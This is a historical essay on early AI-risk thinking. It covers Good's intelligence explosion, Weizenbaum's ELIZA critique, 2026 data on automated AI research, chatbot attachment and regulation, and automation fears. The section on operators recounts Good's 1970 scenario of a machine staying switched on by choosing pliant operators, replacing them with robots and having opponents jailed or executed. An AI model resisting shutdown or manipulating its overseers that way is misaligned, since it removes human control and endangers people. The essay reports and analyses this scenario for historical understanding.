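Good had considered a ceiling in 1962 and called it "odds on" that there wasn't one. In a note he gave part of a reason, which was that human brain cells may be as small as they can be without making their signals too noisy, and the head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy. If so, the limits on human intelligence come from the human body, which machines don't have. He also considered the opposite possibility, that a brain with too many cells would become impossible to organise, as companies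 and countries can. Neither idea gives a value for *r*, but the first is a decent argument against assuming that the limit is just above the cleverest people.

Yudkowsky proposed using evolution as evidence. The brains of human ancestors grew over time, which he took to mean that the benefit of extra brain size was increasing, presumably because the wiring had improved. This is useful evidence that growing brains did not quickly run into diminishing returns. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it lacked the feedback that makes Good's argument distinctive, because ancestors with larger brains did not design their children's brains.

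David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, lists Good among the foundational figures in AI who have defended the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving machines would bring a fundamental discontinuity in human history. He calls its claims ambitious. Good's paper is an early statement of the hypothesis but offers little defence of it, because it asserts the growth that was later debated.

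### The operators, the zombies and the philosophers

By 1970 Good was giving more thought to what might go wrong. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. The same article discussed "press-button peace", a scheme for international cooperation run through computers, so he had not given up hope that machines could help bring peace.

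The article also discusses the suggestion that people could always cut off the power. Wiener had objected that operators may not know when to do so. Good's objection, in a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, was that the machine might influence who operated it. He imagined it recommending high pay and choosing older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it would replace them with robots. It would have its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

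Until the robots arrive, Good's machine only advises people and never uses force. People still make the decisions, but the machine's advice is good enough that they generally take it. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines "just as we should with politicians". The comparison is apt because a politician can also keep his position by choosing the officials who might remove him.

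The scenario assumes that the machine wants to stay on. In 1962 Good had already answered the objection that machines cannot want anything. He said that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. The first point is enough to meet the objection, since a machine with an aim, like the robot sent for coffee, has a reason to stay on.

Good then asked what would be lost if machines replaced people. If the machines were not conscious, their society might carry on in complicated and interesting ways with nobody to experience it. He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a value of zero. He thought that was better than many past human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, because he gave those a negative value. This way of valuing extinction counts only the lives that are lived and gives no weight to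 the better societies that people might have gone on to build.

In 1982 Good returned to the question of giving machines the right aims. He wrote that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems, including those of ethics, after 2,500 years. He thought people could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers.

This plan repeats the docility proviso and has the same difficulty. If the machine produced a theory of ethics that most people found repellent, they would have to decide whether it understood ethics better than they did or had the wrong aims to begin with, and they could hardly settle that by asking it. People can often check a proof they could not have found, so the plan is not absurd, but ethics has few proofs that everyone accepts. Good had said in 1959 that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human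 beings, but by 1982 he was considering building the machine before anyone knew how to state that aim.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, may have been the only person who knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

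In it Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, said those were his words during the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He also wrote that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that he thought people were lemmings.

Barrat is the only source for this, but he quotes Good directly, and the meaning is clear. Good wrote that he "suspects" it, which is weaker than believing it. The biography is playful, but so is nearly everything Good wrote on the subject. In 1965 he had insisted that remarks which might look fanciful seemed to him "very real and urgent".

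Good had changed his mind about politics more than about machines. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their countries' rivalry by joining together. By 1998 he thought the rivalry would prevent anyone from stopping, which was close to Butler's argument from competition. He had raised the possibility of extermination as early as 1959, but he had since lost his confidence that people, or their machines, would cooperate.

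Between 1998 and the publication of Barrat's book, anyone who came across Good's view would have found the optimistic version, unless they knew Pendleton. In 2005, for example, Virginia Tech issued a three-page reprint from Good's 1965 paper as a technical report, and its abstract still begins with the sentence about survival.

### An argument that few people used

Good himself wrote in 1965 that it was "curious" how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction, and he cited Bowden's remark on television as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook it. Bowden had considered only a machine as clever as a person, so he had missed the intelligence explosion rather than rejected it.

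The closest thing to a published objection appeared in Good's own book. In a note at the end of the 1962 chapter, one of the other editors argued that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them. The general point is sound, and it amounts to saying that *r* may be low in some fields. The editor also suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage where they could draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

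Arthur Samuel's claim that human understanding must always come first would also rule out an intelligence explosion, though he did not mention Good. In a 1959 article, Good had already written that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected this to result from reinforcement. The two men disagreed about the point the explosion depends on, and neither seems to have answered the other.

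The reader who accused *AI Risk & Opportunity* of leaving out the sceptics was asked for criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993 and offered none. The editor's note and Samuel's remark are two small examples, though only the editor's note was a reply to Good. At least one writer also echoed Good. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. This combines Good's opening sentence with Good's doubt about it, and Lukasiewicz added little except that it was hopeless to predict what would follow.

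Good's idea was therefore mostly unused rather than rejected. He had presented it at a conference in Los Angeles and to IEEE engineers, and published it in *Advances in Computers*, which specialists read. But the argument fills part of a four-page section in a paper of about fifty pages, most of which concerns memory, meaning and groups of brain cells. Someone who wanted a theory of the brain would have had to read past Good's discussion of megakeynes and his suggestion that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The 1970 article seems to have attracted more notice for what Good let slip about his secret work with Turing than for the association he proposed.

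The argument was also hard to use. Wiener had given programmers a question to ask about their own machines, but in 1965 no machine could design much, so there were no gains to measure and nothing to control. Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later read the argument and built on it, but a panel of AI researchers that discussed the idea in 2008–09 was still mostly sceptical.

### AI research by AI in 2026

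AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so Good's loop is no longer purely hypothetical. Two companies publish measures of how much of this work the models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. The figure needs an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

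In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene.

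Neither system is ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since he required a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. But the feedback he described begins earlier, as soon as AI speeds up the research that improves AI, even slightly. Its importance depends on how strong the effect is.

So far the speedup looks modest. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, although Claude leads a quarter of the work. Partial automation has a limited effect on the overall pace. If 26 per cent of the research took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. A share of the work is not quite the same as a share of the time, but the slower human part limits the overall pace in either case.

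The same arithmetic explains why the early figures are not very reassuring. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when few tasks are left for people. A company could therefore report modest gains for years and then very large ones, unless the last tasks are the hardest to automate, as they often are.

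None of these measures gives a value for *r*. To estimate it, researchers would need to know whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner when money and computing power stay the same. But the companies keep buying more chips, and progress that speeds up for that reason is not an intelligence explosion, because it would slow down again when the spending did.

The subject is at least no longer considered eccentric. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the intelligence explosion. Good's phrase is now so common that people who use it may not have read him. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are already automating AI research, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

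## Joseph Weizenbaum's warning about trusting machines with human judgement, 1966 to 2026

Joseph Weizenbaum's warning grew out of ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that answered typed English sentences without understanding them. He had left Nazi Germany with his parents at 13, helped General Electric computerise the Bank of America's cheques in the 1950s, and joined MIT in 1963. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers, even if computers could make them well.

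### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program took its lines from a script, and that the only serious scripts written by then made it respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would. These therapists, who follow the psychologist Carl Rogers, leave most of the talking to the patient. Weizenbaum chose the role because a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. The program could therefore continue the conversation without knowing anything about boats.

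ELIZA scans each sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others, and tries the templates that belong to the keyword it has picked. One template looks for "you" followed somewhere later by "me". Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", it does the following:

| Part of the sentence | What the program does with it |
|---|---|
| It seems that | drops it |
| you | changes it to "I" |
| hate | keeps it |
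| me | changes it to "you" |

The program then puts a stock phrase in front and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any words between "you" and "me", including nonsense.

When ELIZA finds no keyword, it outputs an empty remark or returns to something the user said earlier. In the paper's sample conversation, the user says near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, while talking about her father, she types only "Bullies". The program replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, and it looks as though a therapist has made a connection. In a second article, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that this was the only reply that drew on anything except the sentence just before it, so readers who found the rest of the conversation continuous had supplied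 the continuity themselves.

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on human-machine conversation, not to invent the chatbot. He also hoped to make such programs seem less magical. At the start of his 1966 paper, he predicted that once readers saw how such a program worked, they would move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

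### From anecdote to alarm

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 Weizenbaum told this story as evidence that the program succeeded in keeping up its illusion.

By 1976 the same kind of behaviour disturbed him. He wrote that a very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, dates that sentence to 1967, but the page number it gives, 7, fits the 1976 book and not the 1967 article, which starts on page 474. His alarm therefore seems to have developed over several years rather than on the day his secretary sent him out.

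Other people's enthusiasm helped change Weizenbaum's mind. In *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* (1966), the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had written a parody of a therapist, and members of the profession were proposing to treat patients with something like it.

The secretary's behaviour also contradicted an assumption Weizenbaum had made. In 1962 he had written that one could measure the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by the share of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. On that view, explaining the trick ends the illusion, but his secretary wanted privacy even though she was not fooled.

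### Decisions a computer ought not to make

Weizenbaum objected that computers would make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces. His book does not predict that computers will fail. He accepted that they could make such judgements and might sometimes get them right. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence.

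The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan reduced the book to three steps. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, put it:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some of human experience.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

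Weizenbaum defended the second step by pointing to how people learn. He argued that a computer must deal with the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs, however powerful it becomes.

Weizenbaum had used half of this argument in 1967 and drawn a much more relaxed conclusion from it. He wrote then that nobody fully understands anybody else, because that would mean sharing the other person's entire life. People settle for understanding that is good enough for their purpose, and he thought a machine was no more handicapped than he was, as a man, in trying to understand female jealousy. That is still a decent objection to the book. If one person can judge another without having shared their life, then not having shared it can't by itself disqualify a machine. Weizenbaum needed to show that the difference between a machine's life and a person's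 is of another kind than the difference between two people's lives.

Weizenbaum's point about responsibility would apply even if a computer understood defendants better than any judge does. In 1972 he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves nobody to argue with and no reasons to challenge. Someone who loses in court today can attack the judge's reasons and hold the judge to account for them.

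Weizenbaum worried about what people were ready to believe about machines and hand over to them, rather than about machines taking control. Turing and Good had imagined machines cleverer than people, and in their accounts the danger grew with the machine's ability. Weizenbaum saw danger already in ELIZA, a program that swapped pronouns. Even a working off switch would not help, because people who had come to rely on the program would not want to press it. His closest predecessor was Wiener, who had mocked "gadget worshipers" for shifting blame onto machines.

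### John McCarthy's "An Unreasonable Book"

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, had once kept his distance from Wiener to avoid arguing with him, but he criticized Weizenbaum openly. In his review, "An Unreasonable Book" (1976), he called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent".

McCarthy made a strong argument for allowing computers to provide therapy. He reasoned that a computer should not do a task that should not be done at all. But if the task should be done, and a program cured patients after passing the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects, he saw no remaining objection. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that no cure could justify the harm to human culture.

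McCarthy answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. On this view, the damage counts against the treatment, and a proper test would find it. This answer addresses harm to patients but not the harm that worried Weizenbaum more, a change in how everyone thinks about people, which would not show up in a trial of a few hundred patients. But Weizenbaum offered no other way to detect that change, and he described it as something he believed.

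McCarthy worried most about Weizenbaum's use of the word "obscene" for whole classes of research, including projects to substitute a computer for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He asked how a poor graduate student could be sure his work was not obscene. He thought such a vague moral standard would help people who wanted power to approve or forbid scientific work, and he named activists who were already seeking that power.

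Weizenbaum said that people should discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them, and that nobody needs an expert's guidance on moral questions. Buchanan found little comfort in that, since we do not know what another person's conscience tells him. He also criticized the book's weakest passage, where Weizenbaum asks why the case against treating everything as an object should need explaining at all. Buchanan asked how the public or its representatives can make an informed decision if scientists give no reasons for stopping a line of research.

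McCarthy answered the claim that computers lack the necessary experience by citing people who cannot see, hear or speak but still develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that people can do without much ordinary experience. It less clearly supports the case for machines, since a child who cannot see or hear still has a body and, usually, a family.

The exchange was bad-tempered. McCarthy had written that the book owed much to the "new left", and Weizenbaum compared this to calling someone a "commie". But McCarthy agreed to drop that sentence, and he admitted that he had overstated science as a source of knowledge and misread one passage. He also said that there was no computer therapist he would support and that work on one was premature. In April 1976 neither man wanted to send a patient to a computer, but they disagreed about whether anyone should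 ever try.

McCarthy proposed a public debate at MIT. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) was still complaining that McCarthy seemed reluctant to correct his review.

### What other reviewers conceded, and his later standing

Joshua Lederberg (1976), a geneticist and Nobel laureate, was nearly as critical. He thought it was obscurantism to declare the human mind beyond explanation, and recalled that biologists who thought chemistry could never explain heredity had delayed the understanding of DNA. He also disputed Weizenbaum's link between a mechanistic view of man and Nazism, because the Nazis believed in a special life force and claimed more of it for themselves. And he didn't share Weizenbaum's confidence in picking out dangerous inventions, since machines that understood speech might make wire-tapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's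 words.

Lederberg disliked nearly everything in the book but granted it one "persuasive kernel". He agreed that compassion and judgement need lifelong experience of being human, so many realms should stay human, and that people who neglect their own responsibility for moral decisions will deserve what follows. This is most of Weizenbaum's conclusion. Lederberg noted on one typescript of his review that the New York Times Book Review had accepted it but, as far as he knew, had never printed it.

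At MIT, Benjamin Kuipers told McCarthy that his review was very well done and enclosed a list of the book's good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers wrote that the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured important concerns. Buchanan thought Wiener had raised the same concerns in a less inflammatory way, and he preferred Wiener's advice, which was to give people and computers the tasks that suit each. He wanted programs that could show their line of reasoning, and managers who understood it and were willing to overrule it. Where a program can show its reasoning, that is a good answer to the worry about responsibility.

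AI researchers read Weizenbaum's warning and argued against it in print, with some ridicule. Stanford planned to issue the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan together and invited Weizenbaum to comment on them, which is more attention than Wiener or Good ever got from the field.

Weizenbaum's job was never in question, as he had been a full professor since 1970, but his colleagues stopped listening. When he reviewed a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in 1983, they replied with an open letter in The New York Review of Books and told him that his friends in computer science were "really getting bored". In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy said he had already commented on such views at more than sufficient length.

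He had admirers outside AI. A letter to Physics Today, *Book-review complaint* (1977), called the book "profound and seminal" and regretted that the magazine had chosen McCarthy to review it. Germany later named a research institute on digital society after him. But Sarasin (2022), who reread the whole book more than forty years after its German edition, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

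### Attachment to chatbots since 2022

With ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people began typing to a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary had, and researchers could now measure the reactions he had only observed.

The largest experiment so far came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These differences had modest, mixed effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever group they were in.

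That last result does not prove that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Serious attachment to chatbots appears to be rare, but so many people use them that the total is still large. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own definition of heightened attachment.

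McCarthy's test has also begun. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and kept the others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose members rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. McCarthy would have counted that bond in the program's favour, while Weizenbaum would have worried about it. The trial cannot settle which of them is right, but it makes it harder to say that such a system could not help anyone.

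### Lawsuits and new laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of conversation with an invented character on the company's chatbot service, Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had made their son dependent on it and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Neither the settlement nor the Raines' complaint establishes what caused the deaths.

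California passed its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

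These rules address deception by requiring disclosure, but people can still become attached to a program they know is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a machine when she became attached to it, so a notice would have told her nothing.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address attachment more directly. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents.

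Neither the California statute nor the Chinese draft mentions Weizenbaum or ELIZA. In California, Garcia campaigned for the bill, and the teenagers' deaths explain its passage better than Weizenbaum's 1976 book does. Lawmakers seem to have rediscovered the concern, but it reached researchers through a term named after his program, the "ELIZA effect", which means the habit of reading understanding into a computer's words. *The Limits of Computation* returns to his book to criticise ChatGPT.

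### The limit that few people adopted

Attachment and deception were the smaller part of Weizenbaum's argument. His main claim, that people should not hand certain decisions to machines however well the machines make them, has had much less success. California and China regulate how artificial companions behave, but both allow companies to sell them.

One partial exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which says in a recital that AI may support judges but that humans must still make the final decision. This is close to what Weizenbaum wanted for the courts, although recitals guide how a law is read and impose no duties of their own.

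Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, while letting licensed therapists use it for tasks such as paperwork. This is nearly the rule Weizenbaum asked for, but for different reasons. The state said it was protecting patients from unqualified products and therapists from losing their jobs. If a program were shown to be safe and effective, the state's first reason would be weaker, but Weizenbaum would still have objected to its use.

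## Three contrasting cases: lost jobs, opaque machines and unintended harm

The fear that machines will take people's jobs, one of the reasons for the Illinois ban, goes back at least to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. It has always drawn wide attention and keeps returning, although the predicted mass unemployment has not happened. Warnings about machines whose reasoning nobody can follow, and about machines that do damage while pursuing a goal, drew much less attention in the 1980s and 1990s. Both problems now occur in commercial products.

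### Wiener's letter to the car workers

Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, told the leader of the American car workers' union that a large corporation had asked him whether to start making automatic controls. He had no doubt that the technical answer was to build a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, turn the shafts that work the machinery, and receive feedback on the shafts' positions. The same computer could run a different process with a different program. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees".

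He had refused to advise the company, but he expected others to reach the same idea soon, so he offered Reuther a choice. The union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. He promised to support the union either way, without payment.

Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two years if a war drew workers away and industry hurried to replace them with machines. He expected disaster if the machines stayed "in the hands of the present industrial set-up".

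Reuther telegraphed back that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet. Their correspondence lasted about three years, according to SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952*. But the union never went into the computer business. In 1955 it won payments from Ford that topped up unemployment benefit for laid-off members. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in Dissent, quotes Reuther's hope that such a programme would help secure "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" in the years of transition. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener was frustrated and suspected that labour leaders had a limited view of what was coming.

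The Korean War began ten months after the letter, and American unemployment stayed around 3 per cent from 1951 to 1953. This was not quite a fair test of the two-year forecast, since the war mobilised far fewer people than the Second World War had. The twenty-year forecast failed more clearly, as unemployment was 3.5 per cent in 1969. However, Wiener had a point about the workers in Reuther's union. The same post reports that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s, including 160,000 of the union's members.

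### The Triple Revolution and the commission of 1966

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about weapons, human rights and, mainly, "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines. According to a committee pamphlet, the White House soon replied, and the leaders of both parties in Congress also got copies.

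The signatories argued that most people gain the right to consume by holding a job. If machines do most of the producing, people without jobs can't buy what the machines could make, so firms produce less and more people lose their jobs. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It did not want to slow the machines down.

The memorandum supported this with figures. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, faster than before. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent, or about 4 million people, but the signatories thought the true number was over 8 million because many people had stopped looking for work. They attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts.

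The worry extended beyond radicals. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a hearing that considered a national commission on automation, and includes letters from the president of the machinists' union and the chairman of United Aircraft. Congress set up the commission that August. Its members included Reuther, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow.

The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the memorandum's diagnosis. It found that growth in output per hour had risen from about 2 per cent a year before 1947 to 3.2 per cent afterwards, which was not a sharp break. It attributed unemployment to demand that had grown too slowly to keep up with productivity and the number of workers. It concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". But the commissioners agreed that particular workers would suffer, and they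 recommended public jobs and a minimum family income, a milder version of the memorandum's remedy.

The memorandum's signatories were roughly right about how much growth it would take to reduce unemployment, but wrong to think that demand could not grow so fast. They estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment rising, and by another $40–60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, or $100–120 billion in total over two years. Between 1964 and 1966, output grew by about $130 billion, perhaps a quarter of it inflation, and unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent.

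War spending may have hidden the problem for a time. The signatories had said that military and space spending, then about a tenth of the economy, was holding unemployment down, and the Vietnam War soon increased that spending. But by 2000 defence took only about 3 per cent of output, unemployment was 4 per cent, and the number of jobs had risen from 69 million in 1964 to about 137 million.

### Why the fear of lost jobs keeps returning

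Fear of technological unemployment returns during slumps. Ronald Bailey, a science writer at Reason magazine, revisited Wiener's letter in *Were the Luddites right?*, when unemployment was still near 8 per cent after the Great Recession and some academics thought the age of technological unemployment had begun. He pointed out that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted had not occurred. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Three years later the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at about 9 per cent across 21 rich countries. They looked at the tasks people do within each occupation, many of which are hard to automate even when the rest of the job is not. By late 2019 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent.

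In CSIS's opinion piece *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of that Washington think tank takes this record as settling the matter, because some jobs disappear and more appear. He cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay on the subject for the view that such fears had always proved wrong. Keynes in fact expected technological unemployment, though he called it a temporary phase. The record is good evidence against predicting a crisis just because machines are improving. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could also do the new jobs, since people found work after earlier waves of automation partly because they could still do things that machines could not.

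The best current evidence of harm concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, the same economists had used American payroll records to put the gap at 13 per cent.

A gap of 19 per cent could arise without any fall in employment in the exposed jobs, if employment there stayed at 100 while their peers' employment grew to 123. Young people may simply not have been hired, which is bad for them but very different from a factory without employees.

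Other studies have found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of them. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Both studies are older than the Stanford update and may not contradict it. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of all employment, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would cut the national total by less than 0.4 per cent, even if none of those affected found other work.

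The gap could also have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In their first study, the Stanford economists still found the decline when they compared workers within the same firm and when they left out technology firms. Interest rates alone are therefore an unlikely cause, though they may have hurt exposed jobs more than others within a firm. The title of their 2026 paper rules out, so far, the larger claim that Wiener and the memorandum made.

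### Machines that cannot explain themselves

Danny Kopec, an American chess master, studied machine intelligence at Edinburgh under Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley Park with Turing and Good. In 1983 Kopec and Michie wrote a report for the European Commission, *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. They warned that people were coming to rely on machines whose workings did not match the way people think.

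Chess provided a harmless example of an opaque machine. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out a table of the best move for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen should normally win. Thompson invited two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try it against the machine, but its defence bewildered them with moves such as separating the rook from its king. They wanted to ask about its strategy, but as Michie (1985) tells it, the only possible answer was "It's in the table." The table contained moves but no concepts, such as a plan or a threat, that could explain them.

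Michie explained the difficulty with what he called the human window. Four chess pieces can stand on the board in about 15 million ways, including mirror images and illegal positions. Someone who memorised one a second would need nearly six months without sleep. Working out each move afresh is no easier, because looking 30 moves ahead for both sides, with only ten choices at each turn, produces 10⁶⁰ lines of play. People can use only methods that need modest amounts of both memory and calculation, but a machine may exceed both limits.

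The serious example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident is a good example of a mismatch between a machine and its users, but a weaker example of reasoning too complicated to follow, because a better-placed sensor would have cleared up the confusion.

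Others had noticed the same thing. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) attributed Three Mile Island partly to operators' wrong picture of the system and raised concerns about military commanders in a crisis. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits Michie with first identifying the mismatch, in 1982. The title of *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (Michie, 1980) suggests he was already working on it two years earlier. Good had touched on it in 1959.

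Michie's remedy was to make machines express their knowledge in concepts that people can grasp. In 1988 he proposed a scale for learning machines. A weak learner only improves with experience, while a strong one can also state what it has learned. An "ultra-strong" learner can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better afterwards.

A small group of researchers has continued this line of thought. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) starts from the chess table and requires every decision by a machine to come with an explanation that a person could refute. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) builds on the human window, and adds that an explanation can make understanding worse if following it means searching through more possibilities than a person can hold in mind. Stephen Muggleton, who co-wrote the second paper, had been Michie's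 doctoral student, so this is a revival in the strict sense, with the ideas passed from teacher to student as well as through print.

The larger field of interpretability, which tries to find out what goes on inside neural networks, appears to have started afresh by studying the networks themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read research agenda, mentions the problem of understanding complicated systems and cites work on it from the previous couple of years. Its 170 references include nothing by Kopec or Michie. Explainability researchers sometimes cite older work. The bibliography of *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), for example, lists work from the early 1990s on an expert system that interpreted heart scans and could explain its diagnoses.

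Some recent results come close to the ultra-strong learning Michie wanted. One comes from chess, the game where he had found the problem. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play, and showed examples of them to four leading grandmasters. All four then solved more of the program's puzzles than before.

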